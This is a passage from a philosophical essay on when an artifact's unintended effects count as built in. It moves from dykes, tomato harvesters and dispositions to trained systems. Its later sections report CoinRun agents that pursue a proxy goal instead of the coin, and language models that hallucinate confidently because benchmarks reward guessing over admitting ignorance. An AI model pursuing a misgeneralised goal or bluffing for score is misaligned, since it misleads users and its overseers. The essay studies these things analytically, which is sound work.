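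Their examples are a sea dyke and a kitchen knife. Engineers design dykes to keep people safe from floods, and dykes do keep them safe, so a dyke embodies safety. A knife cuts bread, which is good for people's health, but cutlers don't design knives to promote health, so an ordinary knife doesn't embody health. This gives an answer to Pitt, because a technical artifact is more than a lump of matter. If the maker's purposes are part of what makes something a dyke, as they are in some theories of function, then its embodying safety is no more puzzling than its being a dyke.

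This answer excludes unintended effects. The tomato harvester presumably embodies efficiency, but nothing about small farms or pickers, whatever it did to them. A flight of steps doesn't embody the exclusion of wheelchair users unless the architect wanted to exclude them. Van de Poel has elsewhere distinguished the values an artifact embodies from those people realise by using it, so he can place such effects in the second category. But Winner argued that some of the worst effects are both unplanned and predictable from the design, and an account of embodied values that leaves them out seems to miss much of what worries people about technology.

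In 2021 the philosopher Michael Klenk raised further problems for this account. If a manufacturer copies a product exactly but has different aims from the original designer, the two products embody different values even though they are physically identical, and nobody could discover the difference by inspecting them. It is also unclear whose intentions count when several designers want different things. And an artifact's value could never change, because nobody can change the intentions that people had when they designed it. For instance, people have used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons, but on this account that makes no difference to the values the players embody.

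The problem of identical copies seems to me the least serious of these. Kroes and van de Poel compare the value they have in mind to that of a wedding ring, and a perfect copy of your ring would not have that value. A thing's history can affect its value even if nobody can see that history. It is odder that an artifact's value should stay the same however people adapt it.

Klenk's alternative uses the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an animal. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which differs between a child and an adult. On Klenk's account, an artifact embodies a value if and only if it affords certain people an ability in certain conditions and there is reason to welcome or oppose that ability. An AK-47 rifle gives many people the ability to kill easily, which is a reason to call it bad, whatever its designer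 intended. The rifle would still have this affordance on an uninhabited planet, because the affordance is what someone could do with the rifle.

The difficulty is that nearly everything affords killing. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a man takes years to murder his victim with a spoon. He replies that we should ask how many people an object enables to kill, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He admits that any definition of "normal" will probably depend on practical interests. In *How Artifacts Afford*, Davis also proposes asking how, for whom and under what circumstances an object affords something, instead of what it affords. She grades affordances by force, from making an action slightly easier to leaving no alternative. A step in front of a shop hardly affects most customers, slows down someone with a pram, and stops a person in a wheelchair.

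Affordances account well for rifles and steps, but less well for the harvester. It lets a grower pick tomatoes cheaply, which on its own is welcome. No single grower drives a neighbour out of business with the machine. That happens because hundreds of growers use their machines at once and the smaller farms can't match their costs. Stretching the account to say that the machine affords growers the ability to do without pickers, and that there is some reason to oppose this, would still leave out the many side effects that are not abilities at all. A refrigerator, for example, warms the kitchen without enabling anybody to do anything. Dropping the requirement of design intent therefore allows the account to include unintended effects on what users can do, but something else has to cover the effects on people who never touch the artifact.

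### Tins, bows and ultrasound

The American philosopher Don Ihde used the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. The name recalls the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for judging a poem by what its author intended. Standard examples of the designer fallacy include Bell's telephone and Edison's phonograph.

Ihde explains this by calling technologies multistable, a word he takes from the study of ambiguous drawings. Most people can see the Necker cube, for example, a line drawing of a cube, as facing in either of two directions. Similarly, an artifact can settle into different uses in different cultures. In one of Ihde's examples, gold prospectors in New Guinea threw away their sardine tins, and the local people made them into the centrepieces of elaborate headdresses. In another, English longbowmen stood on the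 ground and drew bows about as tall as themselves, while Mongol archers shot much shorter bows from horseback.

A designer therefore can't determine what people will do with an artifact, but she may still be able to determine what it will do in a given use. A bent bow stores energy and passes most of it to the arrow, whether the archer is standing in a field or riding a horse. A full-length longbow is also awkward on horseback, so its shape favours some uses even where it doesn't dictate one.

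Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who builds on Ihde's work, argues that artifacts mediate between people and their world, meaning that they help shape what people perceive and how they act. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image on the screen shows the fetus apart from the mother's body, often much larger than life, and doctors can measure it for signs of disease. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and its parents have to decide what to do about the results. Even parents who refuse the scan have made a decision that earlier generations never faced. The scanner can have these effects even if nobody designed it to.

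Kudina (2024), in *Moral hermeneutics and technology*, extends the idea to values, arguing that technologies can change what people mean by them. If so, a product designed to protect privacy, for example, may change what its users consider private. That makes it even harder to settle an artifact's value during design.

Verbeek suggests that designers analyse in advance how a product might influence its users' perceptions and actions, and that they involve users and other affected people in the assessment while the design can still change. This advice would make little sense if artifacts had no tendencies of their own, because designers could then anticipate only people's whims.

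### Who owns the harvester?

Multistability has limits, and without them an artifact would have no effects worth calling its own. A sardine tin can be a container or an ornament, but no culture will ever shoot arrows with it. It also rusts in a headdress just as it would on a rubbish heap. Some of an artifact's tendencies persist in every use people find for it.

Other tendencies depend on a practice, a settled way of using the thing together with the skills, rules and institutions around it. The Glasgow obstetrician Ian Donald began his work on ultrasound in the 1950s with equipment that industry used to find flaws in metal. In both settings, pulses of sound bounce back from the boundaries between different materials, but the decisions that Verbeek describes arise only where doctors scan pregnancies and can offer something to do about what they find. These decisions arise in one hospital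 after another because the hospitals share that practice.

Winner gives figures for two effects of the tomato harvester, a fall in the number of growers and a loss of picking jobs, and the first depended more on how the machine was used. If twenty small farms had formed a cooperative and shared one harvester, they could have spread its price over as many tons as a large farm did, and more of them might have survived. The loss of picking jobs would have been much harder to avoid. A cooperative's harvester replaces pickers just as a rich grower's does, because it was designed to go through the field once in place of a crew that went through several times. Different ownership could have changed who gained from the savings and whether the pickers found other work, but not how many people the harvest required.

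An artifact with many possible uses can still have built-in tendencies, but anyone who claims one has to name the practice in which it appears. Users also may not be able to escape it easily. Winner observes that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose much of it as they invest money, buy equipment and form habits based on that choice. A California grower in 1975 could in principle have gone back to hand picking, but he would have had to find a crew, pay more for every ton, and sell to canneries whose prices were by then based on machine harvesting.

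## How can a built-in tendency be told from an accidental one?

The tomato harvester might have affected small farms differently under shared ownership. So calling an effect built in also means making a claim about what would happen under other conditions. Philosophers have studied such claims in the theory of dispositions, and biologists have had a similar argument about which animal traits are innate.

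### Packed glass

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with the simplest definition of a disposition, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis. Under this definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

A fragile glass wrapped in enough packing material would not break if struck. But most people would still call it fragile, since its fragility is the reason for packing it. Philosophers say the packing masks the disposition, meaning that it stops the tendency from showing without removing it.

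The definition also fails in the other direction. David Lewis imagined someone who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. A dish within his earshot would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. An effect can therefore follow a certain kind of event every time without the object having a tendency to produce it.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition. They say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. This has the odd result that putting a glass in a box takes away its disposition to break when struck, although the glass itself hasn't changed. Lewis thought that an object's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings, so two identical glasses would be equally fragile wherever they are.

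David Manley and Ryan Wasserman define dispositions in a way that allows for degrees. On their account, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. There are many ways to strike a glass, and a fragile one breaks in enough of them, even if it survives being struck while wrapped in packing. A wine glass is more fragile than a mug because it breaks in a larger proportion of cases. But there are infinitely many possible cases, with no obvious way to count them. Engineers avoid this problem by choosing the cases themselves, for example by dropping a hundred mugs from one metre on to concrete.

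Sometimes the safeguard against an unwanted effect is part of the artifact, like the dampers that keep the Millennium Bridge from swaying. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its disposition, which means keeping the disposition from showing without removing it. If it can, the bridge may still have its old tendency to sway. Choi holds that it can't, so on his view the bridge lost that tendency when the engineers fitted the dampers. Both sides would expect the bridge to stay steady while the dampers work and to sway again if somebody took them off. Whoever maintains the bridge mainly needs to know that the dampers keep it steady.

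### A rock and a scratched nose

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, asks how well a causal relationship would hold if background conditions changed. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered if she had thrown a little earlier, or on a warmer day. Now suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but only because Billy is there and has made this promise. Woodward calls the link between rock and bottle insensitive, and the link between nose and bottle sensitive. Insensitivity is also called stability.

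In a later post, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward notes that whether one thing causes another seems to be a yes-or-no question, but the stability of a causal relation comes in degrees. A shot through the heart at close range would kill you in almost any weather and whatever your income. But if you drop a piece of paper from a tall building, where it lands depends on the wind and the traffic.

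Some background changes matter more than others in judging whether a causal link is stable. A thick steel barrier in front of the bottle would have saved it, but most people would think this too far-fetched to make the link between rock and bottle unstable. Woodward also thinks that people give more weight to removing something from the actual situation, such as Billy's promise, than to adding something, such as a barrier. Which changes matter also depends on the subject. Economists care whether a generalisation still holds when costs change, but not whether it would hold if somebody operated on everyone's brain.

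These judgments depend partly on people's interests, so Woodward recommends saying which changes one has in mind. Two people can disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched and still agree that the bottle would survive behind one.

Stability is also different from never failing. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had never failed that way on the slower Ariane 4. A stable relationship can still have a few exceptions in rare conditions.

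How stable a causal claim is also depends on how it describes the effect. Woodward notes that a claim about exactly how the bottle shatters is more sensitive than the claim that it shatters somehow. Similarly, the claim that snow-covered LED signals will lead to some collisions is much more stable than a claim about the particular collision in Oswego.

How likely a condition is does not by itself settle whether it counts. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe considers the hypothesis that people decide which conditions count by how likely they are. In his example, a woman's genes affect whether she learns to read only because her society is racist. Her chance of learning to read is 90 per cent, but it falls to 5 per cent if she has the genes and the society is racist. The probability that the society is racist is 99 per cent. Judged by likelihood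 alone, the link between her genes and illiteracy is very stable, yet it would be misleading to say that illiteracy is in her genes. Woodward thinks that claims about genetic causes need checking especially against changes in social practices. Claims about artifacts like the tomato harvester need the same check.

### Ducks, thumbs and cowbirds

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz observed female mallards that had grown up only with pintail ducks. They showed no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began the courtship behaviour of their own species as soon as they saw a male mallard. Lorenz concluded that this behaviour was innate because the ducks had not learned it. His critics answered that every trait needs both genes and an environment to develop.

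Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, accepts this criticism but thinks the concept of innateness can be kept. He borrows the idea of canalisation from the biologist C. H. Waddington. A trait is canalised to the degree that development is bound to produce it, despite differences in starting conditions and disturbances along the way. Unlike the ability to speak French, limbs are highly canalised, since they develop in all but the harshest environments.

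Ariew rejects the idea that a trait's being innate is the same as its being highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain most of its variation in a population. Thumbs seem as innate as any trait, but if everybody has them, there is no variation to explain. If a few people lack thumbs because their mothers took a harmful drug during pregnancy, all the variation comes from the environment and heritability is very low. Comparing examples with one another can mislead engineers in the same way. A survey of which refrigerators warm the kitchen more than others could miss that they all warm it.

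Waddington also showed that a trait that begins as a reaction to an unusual environment can become canalised and develop without it. He exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour, and some of them developed a second thorax. He bred from the flies that tended to respond this way, and after about twenty generations some developed the second thorax without ether.

Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery object that there is no single scale for measuring a trait's independence from the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes their comparison of cowbirds and song sparrows. A male cowbird's song depends much less on hearing other males than a song sparrow's does, but it depends more than most sparrows' songs on how females respond during courtship. Which song counts as more canalised therefore depends on which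 influence is considered. Researchers can also overlook an influence. Few people would have guessed, for example, that a male rat's sexual performance as an adult is connected with how his mother licked him as a pup.

This objection applies to artifacts too. Anyone who tested the steel of the tanker *Schenectady* under different loads, but only in warm weather, would have thought it reliably strong. Elizabeth O'Neill suggests that scientists who call a trait innate should always name the environments they mean. The Encyclopedia raises the question of what the word "innate" would then add. For artifacts, "built-in" would still add that the effect comes from the object's constitution, which a list of conditions doesn't show.

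### What people mean by "innate"

Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, argues that the concept is "irretrievably confused" and that scientists should replace it with new, neutral terms. In later work, he and his colleagues identified three ideas that people run together under the word:

- Fixity: the environment does not affect how the trait develops.
- Typicality: most members of the species have it.
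- Function: it serves some purpose.

In one study, people without scientific training read descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song was typical of the species, whether it was fixed, and whether it had a function. Each feature made people more willing to call the song innate, though function had less influence than the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later found that scientists answered much as other people did, although their sample of scientists was fairly small. Someone who learns that a trait is typical may assume without evidence that it is also fixed.

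The term "built-in" can lead people to confuse what is typical of an artifact, what is fixed in it and what it is meant to do. Limescale is typical of kettles in London but not fixed in them, since the same kettle would collect hardly any in Glasgow, where the water is soft. A bicycle with a bent frame pulls to the left on every road, so the tendency is fixed in that bicycle, but it is neither typical of the model nor intended. A sundial is meant to tell the time but can't do so at night.

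Knobe and Samuels also found that people were less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad. If people think about artifacts in the same way, they may be too quick to call a harmful effect an accident.

The word "built-in" is harmless if it refers only to something like fixity over a stated range of conditions. Claims that a tendency is typical or has a purpose then need separate evidence. Alternatively, one could follow Griffiths and give up "built-in" as well.

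### Four questions about an unintended effect

Dispositions, stability and innateness suggest four questions to ask about any unintended effect of an artifact:

1. Which part of the constitution produces it?
2. Over what range of conditions does it appear?
3. Does it survive changes of design that keep the purpose?
4. What would removing it cost the purpose?

Engineers can look for the part responsible for an effect by changing one thing at a time. Sometimes no part is responsible, as when a saw slides off a bench and hits an apprentice. Aristotle would have called that injury accidental.

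To find the range of conditions in which an effect appears, a tester has to vary the conditions, including some that the artifact rarely meets. If the effect never appears, the artifact may lack the tendency, or a mask, such as a damper or a safety guard, may be holding it back. The tester has to remove the mask to find out, preferably in a safe setting.

Comparing different designs with the same purpose shows how closely an effect is tied to that purpose. Most household refrigerators use a compressor, some in caravans run on a gas flame, and some small ones cool by passing an electric current through a junction of two materials. All of them warm the room they stand in. The risk of trapping a child inside, however, came from the old outside latch. Manufacturers replaced it with magnetic strips, which keep the door closed but let a child push it open from inside.

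Whether an effect can be removed is a separate question from how much work or loss of function removing it would involve. Magnetic strips on refrigerator doors keep milk just as cold as latches did. Many supermarkets avoid heating their shops by putting the heat-releasing part of the refrigeration system outdoors, but this requires pipes and a hole in the wall, which few people would want for one refrigerator. Carpenters need a saw's teeth to be sharp, so they cover them when they aren't sawing.

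Biologists have a similar idea called generative entrenchment, which is one of the meanings of "innate" in the Encyclopedia's list. A trait is entrenched if changing it would harm the development of other traits. The danger from the latch was unintended but built in, and the latch would have trapped a child in any weather. Yet the danger was hardly entrenched and was easy to remove.

### Three drawers in three houses

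A hypothetical example shows how design and environment can combine. A joiner makes three kinds of drawer, all with the same narrow gap around them, and puts a hundred of each kind in each of three types of home. The table gives made-up figures for the percentage of drawers that stick at least once in a year.

| Invented figures | Dry flat | Ordinary house | Damp cottage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood, smooth runners | 2 | 5 | 8 |
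| Plywood, rough runners | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Solid pine, smooth runners | 2 | 5 | 58 |

The rough runners add 10 percentage points in every home, which is an effect of design. Moving from a dry flat to an ordinary house adds 3 points for every kind of drawer, which is an effect of environment. In the damp cottage, 58 per cent of the pine drawers stick, but only 8 per cent would if pine behaved like plywood with the same runners. The extra 50 points are an interaction, because they appear only when the drawer is pine and the house is damp. Solid pine swells much more than plywood, and in the cottage it swells enough to fill the gap.

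There is no single correct way to divide the sticking in the damp cottage between the pine and the damp, because their shares depend on which is changed first, and neither order is more correct than the other. The smooth plywood drawer in the dry flat sticks 2 per cent of the time. Changing it to pine adds nothing, and then moving it to the cottage adds 56 points, so the damp seems responsible for the whole increase. Moving the drawer to the cottage first adds only 6 points, and changing it to pine then adds 50, so most of the increase seems due to the pine.

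With the rough runners this problem doesn't arise. They add 10 points and the cottage adds 6, in whichever order the changes come.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised the practice of dividing variation among people into a genetic part and an environmental part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the effects of genes and environment are unlikely to simply add up. When they don't, the effect of each depends on the other, and it makes no sense to say that genes alone determine a difference. Biologists and philosophers still debate how common such interactions are, but where one exists, even better measurement can't divide the variation into separate genetic and environmental parts.

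Averaging across homes hides the interaction between pine and damp, because the result depends on how many of the homes are damp. If a third are damp cottages, pine drawers stick about 17 percentage points more often than smooth plywood ones, which makes pine look worse than rough runners. If only one home in ten is damp, the average difference is 5 points and pine looks better than rough runners, although the drawers are the same.

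A table like this also doesn't show what causes the differences in it. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between statistical effects and measurable factors. The figures for pine would be the same whether the drawers stuck because damp had swollen the wood or because it had warped it, so the joiner would have to take a drawer out and measure it to find out which.

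If he finds that it has swollen, he can say that narrow-gapped pine drawers have a built-in tendency to stick in damp houses. Saying that pine drawers stick would be too general, because in the other homes they stick no more than plywood ones. Whether a tendency is built in therefore depends on the range of conditions considered, and it is also a matter of degree. A refrigerator's tendency to warm the kitchen is more built in than the drawer's tendency to stick, because it appears wherever the refrigerator works.

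The joiner never wanted the drawers to stick, and he doesn't have to put up with it. He could use plywood, or plane a little off the sides of the pine drawers and accept that some dust will get in.

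## What changes when an artifact is trained instead of drawn up?

The joiner chose the pine and the narrow gap, so he knew what he could change when his drawers stuck. Some makers decide much less. They set a test, let an automatic procedure search for something that passes it, and may not know how the result works. Engineers make AI models this way, but the method is easier to follow in a small electronic circuit from the 1990s.

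### A circuit that nobody drew

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that can tell two tones apart, which Thompson produced without designing it. The tones had 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second, and the circuit had to put out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used 100 small cells in one corner of a chip. Software can set what each cell does with its incoming signals and which neighbours those signals come from. The settings for the 100 cells took up 1,800 bits.

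A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, and even a cycle of the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then produced 50 new settings, mostly by combining high-scoring ones and changing a few bits at random. None of the original 50 showed any ability to distinguish the tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it worked except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two or three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

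To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of their outputs constant as he could without harming the circuit. The circuit still worked with only 32 of the 100 cells. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. One of these had an output that went nowhere at all, and holding it constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital chips normally try to suppress such side effects, but this circuit depended on them, much as Simondon's later engines depended on their cooling fins for stiffness.

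The circuit worked perfectly across the temperatures that occurred during the run, a range of about 10 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows one evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

When Thompson tested the fittest circuit on another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The same 1,800 bits behaved slightly differently on a different piece of silicon, so the circuit's behaviour depended on its material as well as on how its connections were arranged. Thompson suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip, because no two chips are exactly alike, but he did not test this in the paper, although popular accounts often report the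 failure as fact.

Thompson had written a test instead of a plan, and the test could go wrong too. Under a simpler scoring method, circuits that only connected the input to the output earned a little credit, and the search got stuck on them. He had to adjust the scoring so that they earned nothing.

### Small balls and green balls

In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a child's toy, a closed tube containing several shelves with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The tube holds balls of different sizes, and each size has its own colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. Sober says that there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because the balls get through the holes by being small. If somebody painted the small balls red, the bottom of the tube would fill with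 red balls.

Thompson's circuit has unintended properties of both sorts. The unconnected cells helped produce the voltage difference on which the circuit was scored, so selection probably favored their influence, though nobody had planned it. The circuit's sensitivity to temperature did not raise its score. It was a by-product of having no clock, because the circuit could measure time only by delays in its own components, which change as the chip warms up.

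The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known account of by-products in a 1979 paper about St Mark's Basilica in Venice. The basilica's main dome rests on four round arches, and between each pair of neighbouring arches is a curved triangular space, which they called a spandrel. They argued that anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets these spaces, although the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted them for the pictures. They thought biologists too often invent a purpose for a trait that is only a by-product of how an animal's body develops.

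Daniel Dennett later objected that builders can fill the corners under a dome in other ways, so these triangles (properly called pendentives) were partly a choice. Aristotle's claim that a saw has to be iron had a similar weakness. But some by-products are harder to avoid than others. The small balls in Sober's toy are green only because the manufacturer painted them that way, whereas a builder who wants to get rid of the triangles has to support the dome another way.

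### The coin at the end of the level

Trained AI systems can acquire by-products as easy to avoid as the green paint. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated one with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must pass monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

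The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the agent had lost its skills in the new levels, it would have died or got stuck instead.

The researchers made the wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A second part of the system, called the critic, estimated how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

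Sober's distinction is harder to apply to running right than to the green paint. The two are alike in one way, since running right went with the coin only because of where the coin happened to be. But a ball's colour does nothing to get it through a hole, whereas running right is how the agent reached the coin in every training level. An agent that looked for coins would have made much the same moves and earned the same reward. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. If nearly all such things in a pond are flies, we can say that natural selection favoured catching flies or that it favoured snapping at dark specks, and nothing in the pond distinguishes the two descriptions.

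Researchers can change the training levels more easily than biologists can change the history of frogs. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to go for the coin after receiving rewards only in levels with the coin at the right. It continued to learn in new levels without rewards, so its trainers needed access to the new conditions.

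More varied training doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they placed the cheese at random within a larger area around the corner during training, the agent did better, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

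In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had.

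The CoinRun agent may have no goal at all, only a habit of moving right. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, proposes intervening on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about one. Langosco and colleagues use a weaker standard, roughly whether assuming a goal predicts the behaviour better than assuming a fixed set of responses. They applied it to a much simpler grid world because the calculation is impractical for most games. Whether it has a goal or a habit, the CoinRun agent runs past many coins, though it misses them less often than a player who couldn't see them would.

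The tendency to run to the right is built into the finished agent, whose learned weights make it do this in level after level. The training method produces the tendency reliably only if the coin is nearly always at the right during training. Under that condition, Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour from several random starting points. Rearranging the coins won't remove the tendency from the finished agent, but an engineer can easily train another agent without it.

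### Birthdays that appear only once

Other by-products are more like the triangles under the dome, such as hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models sometimes make with great confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

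Most language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection. The result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would produce errors even if everything in that collection were true.

They compare producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a judge has to sort a mixture of statements into true and false. Half of the mixture consists of true statements, as common there as in the training text, and half consists of plausible errors chosen at random. A base model can act as the judge if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

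error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error.
- m is the share of the mixture that the model misjudges.
- V is the number of valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability those statements have in the training text.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so the more errors the judge accepts, the more often the model will produce errors. If the judge rejects true statements, a calibrated model gives everything the judge rejects the same total probability as it has in the training text. True statements can account for at most V/E of that total, because there are at most V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must go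 to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the mixture.

A question about somebody's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, V/E, is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a well-calibrated model misjudged 10 per cent of a mixture of these valid and wrong answers, it would give wrong birthdays at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

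Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

The size of m depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species seen, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The birthdays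 that appear once are used to estimate how many the model has never seen, so the result doesn't mean that it forgets them.

The full theorem subtracts other terms, one of which shrinks as the training text grows. With a million training examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so even for a perfectly calibrated model the theorem guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8 per cent. With a billion examples, the minimum is about 19 per cent.

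Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They suggest this is partly because language models handle text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the answer right by spelling out the word first. So a different model can solve the counting problem without any new facts, though no model can work out a stranger's birthday that way.

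### "I don't know"

The bound does not make hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that someone could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its answers than in the training text. The theorem therefore applies most directly to base models, which pretraining pushes towards calibration. Developers train these models further before releasing them, often partly to reduce hallucinations.

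Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that remain mainly on the way people grade models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model therefore scores at least as well by guessing as by admitting ignorance. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

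*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, includes an experiment in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, the model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, this method reduced errors but also lowered the score, so a developer who wanted a high score would have dropped it. When the questions included an explanation of how wrong answers would count, the same method improved the score for all four models. The experiment shows that marking affects which methods look worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing high scores.

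*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Xu and colleagues count any response that differs from a correct answer as hallucination. That presumably includes saying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, so the proof doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods.

This work's notion of truth also has limits. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework counts something as a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but leaves open how to decide difficult cases.

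Avoiding errors also has drawbacks. Vempala, who co-wrote all three papers, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that less calibrated models may be more factual but might produce formulaic, repetitive text. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks checking a model's uncertainty is too expensive for most consumer products, but accepts that it may be worth paying for in critical business systems, where errors cost far more. An architect who doesn't want the triangles under a dome faces a similar choice, because the alternatives have drawbacks too.

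A tendency can be both unintended and inherent, as the heat a refrigerator gives off is. Kalai and colleagues conclude in 2026 that hallucination is an unintended outcome of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM [large language model] deficiency", but their own theorem suggests that hallucination about rare facts is built into well-calibrated base models. They do show that developers can build other models that hallucinate less.

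### Abilities that nobody asked for

Trained systems can also do more than their makers expected. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of a language model emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on some simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Some people worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

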